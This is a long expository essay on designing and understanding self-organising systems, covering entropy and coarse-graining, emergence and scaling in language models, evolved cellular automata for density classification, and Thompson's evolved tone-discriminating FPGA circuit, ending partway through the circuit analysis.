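# Designing and Understanding Complex Self-Organising Systems

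## What it means to design and to understand a self-organising system

In a self-organising system, order arises from interactions among the parts and not from a central plan or controller. A flock of birds turns together and an ant colony feeds itself without any member directing the others. According to *Self-Organizing Systems* (Gershenson, 2024), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby coined the term in 1947 for machines that follow fixed rules yet change their own organisation. Physicists, chemists, biologists and social scientists have since taken it up. Engineers have too, mainly because such systems can adapt to situations their designers did not foresee.

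Engineers now also build systems that work in ways they cannot explain. The clearest example is the large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. The AI company OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Dario Amodei, head of its competitor Anthropic, wrote the same year that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every company at the frontier of the field now has a team trying to find out what its own AI is doing.

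Researchers disagree about how poorly they understand neural networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in a blog post that networks may be easier to understand than his colleagues think. One of his examples is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats. The neuron had seemed impossible to interpret, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cars and cats share. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes both positions.

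A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from neurons in earlier layers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple fixed function to get its output. The network's behaviour depends on the weights. A large language model can have billions or even trillions of them, and nobody knows how to choose good values in advance, so engineers start with random ones. They then train the network to predict the next word in a large body of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this step is repeated a very large number of times. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), which gives this account, compares the engineers during training to a gardener watching a tomato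 plant grow.

### When a system counts as self-organising

Whether a given system fits the definition depends partly on how somebody chooses to describe it. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, make the point with a small calculation. They measure disorder by statistical entropy,

H = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s),

where P(s) is the probability that the system is in state s. Entropy is highest when all states are equally likely and falls as the system comes to favour a few of them, so a fall in H means a gain in order. Their system has four states at the micro level (the description by individual parts): a1, a2, b1 and b2. At the start the probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. Later they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. An observer may track all four states, or may lump them into pairs and track only the pairs. Lumping of this sort is a coarse-graining, a mapping that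 replaces many micro-level details with a few variables at the macro level, the level of the whole.

| What the observer tracks | H before | H after | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states | 1.72 | 1.97 | falls |
| The pairs {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} | 1.00 | 0.97 | rises |
| The pairs {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} | 0.72 | 1.00 | falls |

The system undergoes the same change in every row. A simulated swarm behaves similarly. If its members start out scattered and motionless and then gather, their positions become more ordered and their velocities less ordered.

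Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of observing systems and not a class of systems, which is a little stronger than the calculation warrants. It shows that order is relative to a description. But once an observer has specified the parts and the macro-level property, whether order in that property grows, and whether it comes from the parts' interactions, no longer depends on the observer's preferences. It therefore helps to name the parts and the property before calling a system self-organising.

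An ant colony qualifies as a self-organising system if the description covers both the ants and the colony. The term is not useful to an ecologist who treats the colony as a single element of a forest, or to someone who only lists what each ant does.

The parts of a car interact and together do something that no part does alone. But engineers fixed the place and job of every part beforehand, and the parts of an ordinary car do not change their behaviour over time. Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, therefore considers it redundant to call a car self-organising. He contrasts the car with a swarm of robots, each of which can change what it does as the situation changes.

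Crystals are a borderline case of self-organisation. Their molecules settle into a regular lattice through forces between neighbours, without a controller, and Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, count crystal growth among the natural examples. They also record a narrower usage that reserves the term for processes far from equilibrium, roughly those that last only while energy flows through them. An ant colony meets this condition because it dies without food, whereas a finished crystal can last a century without any energy supply. *Cytoskeletal prestress homeostasis is a biological principle that governs living cell structure*, a cell biology paper, follows the narrower usage and treats low-energy self-assembly as a separate process. For questions about design, though, the source of the pattern matters more than the energy supply, and in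 both crystals and ant colonies the pattern comes from local interactions.

A system can be influenced from outside and still count as self-organising. The physicist Hermann Haken, whose definition *Thermodynamic Efficiency of Interactions in Self-Organizing Systems* quotes, excluded only "specific" interference, the kind that imposes the structure on the system. For example, a fluid heated evenly from below can form hexagons, even though the heating has no hexagonal pattern. Under this definition, a designer can set the conditions for a self-organising system and let the structure form. Researchers disagree about whether training a neural network fits this description. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call the trained weights a kind of self-organised structure, while Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of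 Controlled Emergence*, deny that language models organise themselves by local rules.

### Planned construction and search

Engineers have traditionally worked by planned construction, assembling parts they understand in isolation into a whole that performs a function. Ottino, an engineer writing in *Nature* in 2004, used the elaborate mechanical watch as his example. It is complicated, but a watchmaker can take it apart and reassemble it. He described a complex system as one that shows organisation without a central organising authority, and taking such a system apart may reveal little about how the whole behaves.

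Search means making something by generating candidates and keeping those that score best. Evolution works this way, since organisms vary and the better-adapted ones leave more descendants. Training a neural network is also a search, but it usually keeps a single candidate and improves it in small steps. Stein and Raidl describe it as a search for the network whose predictions deviate least, on average, from the right answers in the training data. Engineers then test the trained network on examples they held back. If it does badly, they change the settings and train again, but nobody decides what a particular weight is for.

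A watchmaker can give a reason for every wheel in a watch, but someone who finds a design by search has only the product and its score. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network contains millions of weights. They add that with the right intermediate language a programmer might one day write such a network directly, without training, though they knew of no such language.

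People can plan a self-organising system, and search can produce something that isn't self-organising. In 1987 Craig Reynolds wrote three rules by hand for simulated birds he called "boids" (stay near the others, match their direction, avoid collisions), and the birds formed flocks. Ottino mentions engineers who let the shape of an airfoil evolve under constraints, but nobody would call the finished airfoil self-organising. Neural networks combine planning and search, since people plan the layout of the neurons and search sets the weights.

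### What understanding can mean

Understanding a system can mean being able to predict what it will do, or being able to control it. It can also mean having a functional decomposition, which is an explanation of the system in terms of its parts and what each part does for the whole, or knowing how the system came about. A good watchmaker understands watches in all four ways, which is probably why we use one word for them.

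A tomato plant illustrates the difference between predicting a system, controlling it, explaining it and knowing its history. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that you can plant the seed, water it and weed around it and still wonder "how on earth does that tomato plant work?" A gardener who has never opened a botany book can predict that the seed will give tomatoes and not beans, and can control the size of the crop by watering and pruning, but she cannot say what any tissue inside the stem is for. A botanist who has never grown anything can explain what the roots, leaves and vessels do, but may still fail to get ripe fruit. A neighbour who only watched the plant all summer knows just the outline of its history.

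The makers of language models are in a position similar to a gardener's, but with far better instruments. They can read every weight and record the output of every internal component for any prompt, but they still cannot use these numbers to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. They can also alter components, which gives them some control over the model's behaviour, but this has turned out to be a poor guide to what each component does. Researchers with strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place have sometimes changed its answers about that concept by altering a different place.

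Lillicrap and Kording think a functional decomposition of such a network would have to be short. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, and any short set of rules leaves out much that would improve play. They suspect that a network able to recognise objects or play Go is similarly hard to compress, because most of what it contains comes from a complicated world. Requiring a short description may be too strict. An airliner has no short description either, and its makers cope by dividing it into systems that different people understand. It is harder to say whether a trained network divides up in that way at all.

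Knowledge of how a system came about also comes in degrees. Lillicrap and Kording say that we "undeniably understand" the code that trains a network. Stein and Raidl say that we do not understand how the network learned. They call this learning opacity and distinguish it from not knowing how the trained network makes its predictions. The two statements are compatible because a person can know the rule for updating a weight without knowing what a trillion updates will produce.

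### The forward and inverse problems

Most of this fits into one formula, a simplified version of one that Li and colleagues use:

y = π(D(x)).

Here x is the state of all the parts, D updates the parts according to their rules for one or more steps, and π maps the resulting state to the behaviour of the whole, y. For Reynolds's birds, x lists every bird's position and velocity, D applies the three rules repeatedly, and π might give the average heading of the flock. The observer chooses how to describe the system by choosing π. The two ways of pairing states in Gershenson and Heylighen's example are two different choices of π for the same system.

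In the forward problem, the parts and rules are given, and the task is to find or explain the behaviour of the whole. Finding a behaviour can be very different from explaining it. Anyone who has a trained network's weights can find its answer to a prompt by running it, but that won't tell them how it will answer the next prompt. An explanation has to cover many cases without running each one. Physicists can do this for gases, using temperature and pressure to predict and control them accurately without knowing the state of each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be explained in the same way, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and retain little of their history, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. In these respects, the weights of a trained network seem more like brain cells than atoms.

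The inverse problem is to find parts and rules such that π(D(x)) = y*, where y* is the wanted behaviour. *On Engineering and Emergence* describes this as the question of how to design local behaviour "so that a certain global behavior emerges". Emergent properties are properties of the whole that the parts lack and that result from the parts' interaction. Li and colleagues note that the problem may have no solution, several solutions, or one that changes abruptly when the target shifts slightly. When there are several, knowing that a system hits its target is not enough to understand it, because this does not reveal which solution the system uses.

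Search avoids the inverse problem by solving the forward problem many times. Each round runs some candidate rules, scores the results and keeps the rules that did well. No step requires an explanation of why a candidate succeeded, so search can produce a working system before anyone understands it.

The formula applies to a neural network in two ways. In the finished network, the parts are neurons and y is the answer. During training, the changing parts are the weights, as in Stein and Raidl's analysis, and the update rule is the learning algorithm. An engineer sets up the training, which then produces the finished network, so someone may understand the training procedure fairly well but hardly understand the network.

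### The claims at issue

Ottino's watchmaker fits the claim that design requires understanding. Language models are a counterexample only if "understanding" means functional decomposition, since their makers know the training procedure and can predict and control the models well enough to sell them. The claim needs a separate test for each sense of "understanding", because it may well hold for some and fail for others.

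Another is that building a system brings understanding of it. Researchers in artificial life, who make lifelike systems out of software, robots and chemicals, rely on something like this when they build such systems to check their theories, a practice that Gershenson and colleagues call the synthetic method. How much a builder understands probably depends on what they had to know to make the system work. Reynolds, for example, had to think of the three rules, whereas nobody had to think of the weights.

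The remaining claim is that people can design a system to be understandable. OpenAI tried this by training small language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For some simple tasks, its researchers could then isolate a small set of parts responsible. Those models are far smaller than the ones people use, and large parts of them remain unexplained. If Cammarata is right, ordinary networks may need less of this treatment than most researchers have assumed. The claim could be true even if design does not require understanding, because an engineer might build a system she does not understand, under constraints chosen to let her understand it afterwards.

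## Emergent properties and why they make prediction and design hard

An emergent property, such as the shape of a flock, belongs to the whole and not to any of the parts. Most people who call a property emergent also mean that it is hard to predict. Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence* uses this difficulty to distinguish emergence from complexity. It calls a phenomenon complex if nobody can describe well what happens in it, and emergent if somebody can describe the parts and their rules but still cannot describe what the whole does.

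### What people mean by emergence

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the subject its slogan, "more is different", in 1972. He accepted that everything obeys the laws of particle physics but denied that anyone could work out chemistry or biology from those laws. Part of his argument concerned symmetry. The laws that govern atoms are the same at every position in space, but the atoms in a crystal occupy only some positions, so a physicist needs new variables to describe the crystal. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take "different" to refer to such new variables and the rules that connect them.

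The philosopher Mark Bedau later defined a narrower notion, weak emergence. A macro-level property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but nobody can derive it except by simulating the system step by step. The exact shape of Reynolds's simulated flock after a thousand steps is probably an example. Strong emergence would be a property that does not follow from the parts and rules at all, so nobody could derive it even with unlimited computing power. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case.

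Strong emergence matters little for explaining what a language model can do, because the model's answer follows from its weights, the prompt and any random numbers used to pick the words. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls these models' abilities genuinely emergent because nobody can derive the whole network's behaviour analytically from the activity of single neurons. But Havlík also grants that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the abilities seem to be emergent only in Bedau's weak sense.

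### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave the word "emergent" a new meaning in machine learning. They called an ability of language models emergent if it is "not present in smaller-scale models but [is] present in large-scale models", and added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Three-digit addition is a typical example. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) also lists unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It notes that the finding worried people because, if useful abilities can appear without warning, dangerous ones can too.

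Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score for whole answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the reply as saying that accuracy jumps while the underlying probabilities of single words or digits change smoothly. Later studies questioned how generally this explanation holds. Others attributed some of the jumps to larger models making better use of examples and instructions in the prompt.

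Even where Schaeffer and colleagues were right and the curve for single digits is smooth, the jump is still real for someone who needs the whole sum. The smooth curve only helps a forecaster who knows which quantity to measure and how it relates to the score that matters.

Recent work has made some of these jumps predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small models, that predicts how a larger one will do. Scaling laws work well for a model's average error in predicting text, but poorly for scores on hard tests, because small models score close to zero and a row of zeros has no trend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by making the tests easier in measured amounts. They showed a model the opening of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked, or they let a stronger model influence each word of the answer. If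 H is the amount of help and C the logarithm of the computing power used in training, accuracy roughly follows

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

with extra terms for a floor and a ceiling. More help has much the same effect as more computing power. Researchers can therefore fit the curve to small models that had help and then set H to zero to forecast the unaided score of a large one. On a set of school mathematics problems, models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations yielded a forecast within 3 percentage points for a model trained with 10²³, which scored 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Over several families of models and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

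An ability can also appear suddenly during a single training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by looking up what followed the same word earlier. Howe trained 30 small networks with identical settings but different random starting weights, and induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In every run, a simpler component that links each word to the previous one formed first. The time at which it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the networks acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), about 975 steps ahead, or roughly 15% of the run. The networks' training error predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

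The same component also gave Howe false alarms in a test designed to provoke them. The test used an artificial language in which linking neighbouring words was useful in itself, and the component formed in all ten networks that could not acquire induction. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring an early behavioural sign. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the 975-step delay between the warning sign and the event. The sign's relative timing was more consistent, with the sign appearing after about 84% of the time to the event across 80 runs.

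Both methods forecast abilities that somebody has already named. Hints require a test with known solutions, and Howe's warning requires knowledge of which component comes first. An ability that nobody has thought to test for can still come as a surprise, and some researchers use "emergent" for just that, an ability or tendency that nobody trained for. (The term "emergent misalignment", for bad behaviour that spreads well beyond the training examples, follows this usage.)

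### A shorter description that still predicts

For emergence, Krakauer and colleagues require a coarse-grained description of the system that is shorter than the full one and still predicts what the system does. Bulk properties such as pressure provide this for a fluid, even when nothing abrupt happens. They think most discussion of emergence in language models is misguided because it relies on surprise or suddenness, which are not part of the concept in other sciences. Performance can also jump without emergence. A half-written program may do nothing until someone adds the last loop, but nobody would call the finished program's output emergent for that reason.

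They also distinguish two sources of emergent order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour through simple interactions. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are bonded, and nobody designed or selected it to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the complexity comes largely from an environment that has shaped the parts one by one through evolution or learning. Brains and language models are examples, as are real flocks, because the birds' habits evolved.

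The distinction affects what an explanation has to contain. A physicist can hope to derive a crystal's structure from a few facts about its atoms. A similar list for a language model would include its architecture and training rule but omit nearly everything it learned from text. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that test scores alone can never show emergence in a language model. Researchers also have to find the coarse-grained variables that the network uses internally.

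One possible example of emergence is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like an internal model of the board in the network. Such a model would be a real compression, but a later study described the same finding as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network relies on a board model.

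Havlík calls a network's abilities emergent because people cannot derive them from the parts, while Krakauer and colleagues would call them emergent only if people could ignore the parts. These views hardly contradict each other, because they describe different features, and a system can have either without the other. The broad definition of emergence covers both, so the useful question about an emergent property is whether it has a short, reliable macro-level description.

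There is an exact way to state this. As before, let x be the state of all the parts, D the rules that update them, and π the mapping from the parts to the macro level. Let Ψ be a proposed law at the macro level. The description is closed if

π(D(x)) = Ψ(π(x))

for every state x. In words, running the system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then applying the macro-level law. When the two differ, Li and colleagues measure the failure by the closure error,

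ε = sup ‖π(D(x)) − Ψ(π(x))‖,

the largest gap over all states x. If ε is zero, someone who knows only the macro-level variables can predict their future exactly. The larger ε is, the more that person's forecasts can suffer from details the summary has left out.

The error can arise even in a ring of six cells. Each cell is on or off, and at every step it takes the majority state among itself and its two neighbours. Let π be the number of cells that are on. If two neighbouring cells are on, both stay on and the count remains 2. If two cells on opposite sides of the ring are on, both turn off and the count drops to 0. A law Ψ that uses only the current count must make the same prediction in both cases. The best prediction is 1, which is wrong by one cell each time, so no choice of Ψ can bring ε below 1. To do better, an observer needs a different π that records whether the cells that are on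 are adjacent.

A summary can be closed without being useful. If π assigns the same value to every state, ε is zero but the law predicts nothing of interest. If π keeps every detail, ε can also be zero, but the law is then just the original system. The definition is also strict because it uses the worst-case error. An ordinary pressure law would fail badly if all the air in a room were moving into one corner, which is possible in principle. Engineers ignore such states because they practically never occur, so an average error would be a better guide for many purposes.

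### Deciding whether most cells are on

The ring of six cells is a small cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that all update together by the same local rule. Researchers have used larger ones to study the forward and inverse problems. In the density classification task, each cell in a ring starts on or off at random. If more than half are on, all the cells must end up on; otherwise, all must end up off. A program with access to the whole ring would only have to count the cells that are on. In the automaton, each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of a few neighbours, yet it must end up in the same state as cells on the far side of the ring.

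Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, used rings of 149 cells and rules of radius 3, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its three neighbours on each side. These seven cells have 2⁷ = 128 possible on-off patterns. A rule assigns a new state to each pattern, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that had tested a billion rules every second since the Big Bang would have tested roughly one in a trillion of them.

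Under the obvious rule, each cell copies the majority of the seven cells it sees. This rule got none of 10,000 random starts right. The ring soon divides into solid blocks of on and off cells, and because the borders between them don't move, the blocks never change.

Crutchfield and colleagues therefore searched with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates evolution. It started with 100 random rules and tried each on 100 starting rings. It kept the best 20 and replaced the other 80 with offspring, each made by combining the tables of two survivors and flipping a few entries at random. Each run lasted 100 generations, and the researchers did 300 runs, examining about 2.4 million rules in total.

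In 11 of the 300 runs, the best rules gave the same answer almost every time. In 280 runs, they expanded blocks of cells. One such rule turns every cell on unless it meets a block of at least eight off cells, which it then spreads around the ring. This works fairly well because long blocks of off cells are more common when most cells are off. But a larger ring is likely to contain a block of eight off cells even when most cells are on, so the method becomes little better than guessing. Only 9 runs produced rules that compared distant parts of the ring. The table gives the share of random starts that typical rules classified correctly.

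| Evolved rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer almost every time | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expands blocks | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Compares regions, with a checkerboard | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Compares regions, with stripes | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |

The best rule that Crutchfield and colleagues mention, which other researchers found with a more elaborate search, got 86.3% right on 149 cells.

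To find out how the checkerboard rule worked, Crutchfield and colleagues plotted its runs as pictures, with on cells black, off cells white, and each time step as a new row below the last. After a short disordered period, the pictures contain only black, white and checkerboard regions. They ignored the regions and studied the boundaries between them, which they called particles. Each kind of boundary moves at a constant speed, and when two meet, their kinds determine the result.

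A boundary with black on its left and white on its right stands still. If white is on the left and black is on the right, a checkerboard forms between them and grows by one cell per step in each direction. Suppose a white region 10 cells wide has black on its left and a black region 30 cells wide on its right. After 10 steps, the checkerboard's left edge has crossed the white region and hits the stationary boundary. The collision creates a new boundary, between black and checkerboard, that moves right at three cells per step. At step 20, it catches up with the checkerboard's right edge and both disappear, leaving solid black where the white region was.

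The checkerboard thus provides a way to compare the sizes of the white and black regions, and the smaller one disappears. If their sizes are closer, both edges reach a stationary boundary before the comparison is complete. A new stationary boundary then forms, displaced by twice the difference between the two widths, and it affects later comparisons over larger distances.

The same analysis explains the weakness of the striped rule. Its boundaries move toward their targets at different speeds, one cell per step on the black side and half a cell per step on the white side. In one run, this difference let a white region of 64 cells beat a black region of 85, so the rule gave the wrong answer.

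Crutchfield and colleagues also tested whether the particles were enough to predict a rule's accuracy. Their models contained only the kinds of particle, their speeds, their collisions, and how often each kind occurred once the initial disorder had cleared. For the checkerboard rule, the model predicted an accuracy of 77.5%, the same as the measured value. For five of its ancestors in the search, the errors ranged from 0 to 5.6 percentage points. In the terms used above, π lists the particles and their positions, and Ψ consists of their speeds and the collision table. The description is not closed from the beginning, because the researchers could not derive the particle frequencies from the starting ring and had to measure them. But once the particles have formed, the macro-level law is nearly enough to predict the rule's accuracy.

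Analysing the particles also helped explain how the search progressed. The checkerboard first appeared in an ancestor from the eighth generation, where suppressing it by changing the relevant entries in the rule's table did not affect the score. By the seventeenth generation, the competition between regions depended on the checkerboard, and suppressing it cut accuracy from about 60% to 54%. Comparing the two tables entry by entry would have been unlikely to reveal that the checkerboard had become useful.

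### No solution or several

Fromm considered how to design the interactions of many simple modules to produce a wanted global structure one of the most fundamental open questions about emergence. The density task shows why there may be no general answer. In 1995 Land and Belew proved that no single two-state rule of finite radius can perform it perfectly on rings of every size. *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (Bušić, Fatès and colleagues, 2011) gives a short proof that also covers probabilistic rules.

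Suppose a perfect rule exists and, in one step, increases the number of on cells in some ring where most cells are already on. A longer ring can be built from many copies of this ring's pattern and a stretch of off cells just long enough to put off cells slightly in the majority. At the next step, each copy gains at least one on cell. Cells near the ends of the off stretch may behave differently, but this effect does not grow with the number of copies, so with enough copies the on cells become the majority. The perfect rule must then turn every cell on, which is the wrong answer for the longer ring because it started with an off majority. Similar arguments exclude the remaining cases, so a perfect rule could never change the number of on cells. But it would have to change that number to turn a mixed ring all on or all off, so no perfect rule exists.

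The proof assumes that one rule must work for rings of every size. On a ring of seven cells, a neighbourhood of radius 3 covers the entire ring, so the simple majority rule gets the right answer in one step.

Other small changes to the task also make it solvable. Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, achieved perfect classification by running two very simple rules one after the other. The first breaks up blocks of matching cells until only cells in the majority state still have matching neighbours, and the second makes those remaining blocks spread. But all the cells have to switch rules at the same moment, so this solution needs a central clock and gives up some of the self-organisation. *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) explains that if cells may use chance, a designer can tune some rules to any accuracy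 short of perfection, though greater accuracy makes them slower.

The density task illustrates all three difficulties that Li and colleagues warn of in inverse problems. First, no rule is perfect on every ring. Second, changing the target slightly, from "perfect" to "as nearly perfect as you like", takes the designer from no solution to a family of them, provided that chance is allowed. Third, a designer content with 75% on 149 cells could have chosen either the checkerboard rule or the striped one, which differ by less than a percentage point on that ring but by almost nine points on 999 cells. This difference can be seen from the particle speeds but not from the score used in the search.

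Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had already devised, for a different purpose, a rule that behaves much like the checkerboard one, so the search found nothing here that people could not invent. Their rule loses less accuracy on larger rings than the rule that scored 86.3%.

### Irreducible systems with predictable summaries

Stephen Wolfram, who began a systematic study of cellular automata in the 1980s, doubted that there are shortcuts for predicting most complex systems. He called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. A well-known example is rule 110, an automaton in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two nearest neighbours. With the right starting pattern, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so a general shortcut for rule 110 would be a shortcut for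 every computation. Bedau's weak emergence is closely related to computational irreducibility. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes in nature are why complex systems have been so hard to model and understand.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, pointed out that scientists rarely want every detail. They looked for ways to coarse-grain simple automata so that the result is also an automaton with its own rule. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), their test is that running the original and then coarse-graining must give the same final picture as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule. This is the closure condition with ε equal to zero. They found such coarse-grainings in all four of Wolfram's behavioural classes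 of automata, including the complex ones. Rule 110 could be coarse-grained into a much simpler, predictable automaton.

This does not refute Wolfram. If someone uses rule 110 to run a long computation, an easily predictable summary cannot in general contain the result, because it would be a shortcut that irreducibility rules out. The coarse-grained automaton may also be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld did show, however, that irreducibility at the micro level does not determine whether a given macro-level question is easy to answer. Krakauer and colleagues cite the pair's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, for their own minimum requirement on emergence.

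The same system can be predictable in one respect and unpredictable in another. As developers scale up a language model, its average error falls smoothly, and they can forecast it well. But they cannot tell from this average whether the model can add three-digit numbers. For that, they need to measure something else, such as how much help the model needs with the task or whether a particular component has formed inside it.

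Emergence thus blocks some explanations and makes others possible. The 128 entries in the checkerboard rule's table describe it completely, but Crutchfield and colleagues compare reading them to studying the electrons in a pocket calculator to learn how it finds square roots. Their own explanation uses three kinds of region, six kinds of boundary and a short list of collisions, and it is possible only because the cells organise themselves into regions.

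The hard part is finding the right variables. In the evolved automata, most of the structure was visible in the pictures. Another automaton, rule 18, looks random until one notices that nearly everywhere every second cell is off. The places where this pattern breaks behave like particles that wander and vanish in pairs. There is no such picture of a network with billions of weights, and an engineer who knows that a good coarse-graining may exist still does not know where to find it.

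## Whether a system must be understood before it can be designed

An engineer who has no good macro-level description of a system may still want to build one. There is a short argument that she cannot:

1. To design a system is to choose its parts so that the whole behaves as wanted, so the designer must foresee how her choices affect the whole.
2. Foreseeing this takes a model of the mechanism by which the parts produce the behaviour.
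3. Therefore, nobody can design a system without a model of its mechanism.

Much of engineering works as the argument assumes. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands) describes engineering's main method as "divide and conquer", which means splitting a system into modules that interact so little that engineers can work on them one at a time. In digital electronics, for example, designers treat every transistor as a switch that is either on or off, although a real transistor can also be in between. Design rules keep this simplification accurate. Many circuits, for instance, have a clock signal that makes each part wait until the others have settled. Such rules exclude any circuit that depends on what happens before the parts settle, even if it would work. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson et al., 1999) hypothesises that conventional designers never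 consider most of the possible circuits.

The first premise holds for someone who must settle on a design before seeing it run, but someone who can easily try many candidates needs less foresight. The genetic algorithm found the checkerboard rule for cellular automata by trial. That rule is an easy test of the argument, because people had already invented a similar one and could explain the new one afterwards. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex provided a harder test with a circuit that relied on an effect nobody had in mind.

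### Thompson's evolved circuit

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry a computer can reconfigure. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute a simple logical function. Thompson reports in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that he used only a 10 × 10 corner. Eighteen bits set the function and connections of each cell, so 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit, giving 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁵⁴²) possible configurations.

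The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

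The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the tones and scored the output. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often combining two parents and flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. Each test took about five seconds. The run of 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. The table describes the best circuit at several stages.

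| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly copies the input | Roughly copies the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Roughly copies the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V, with rare spikes |

The last spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The search had no information that the chip was meant to work as a set of on-off switches, so it kept whatever electrical behaviour raised the score.

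To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that held as many cells as possible at constant values without harming performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells had to remain active. Several of these had no path of connections to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. One of them caused a severe drop in performance when held constant, even though no other cell used the result of its function. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

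### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit worked. They accepted that it might not divide into parts with distinct functions, and asked narrower questions, such as whether it would keep working long term. They varied the input and the temperature, disabled cells and measured power consumption. They also routed internal signals to the outside of the chip, although this sometimes stopped the circuit from working. Finally, they simulated the circuit, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined its ancestors.

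As a first approximation, Thompson and Layzell treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and drew the circuit as three connected parts with feedback loops. From this drawing they worked out that two of the parts should become static within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Measurements confirmed this and showed that the third part was static too. Power consumption fell to its resting level, and a detector built to catch very short pulses found none circulating. The input stays high for 500 microseconds in each cycle of the slow tone and for 50 microseconds in each cycle of the fast one. Throughout that time, they could detect no activity in the circuit. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output had the correct value for the length of the pulse.

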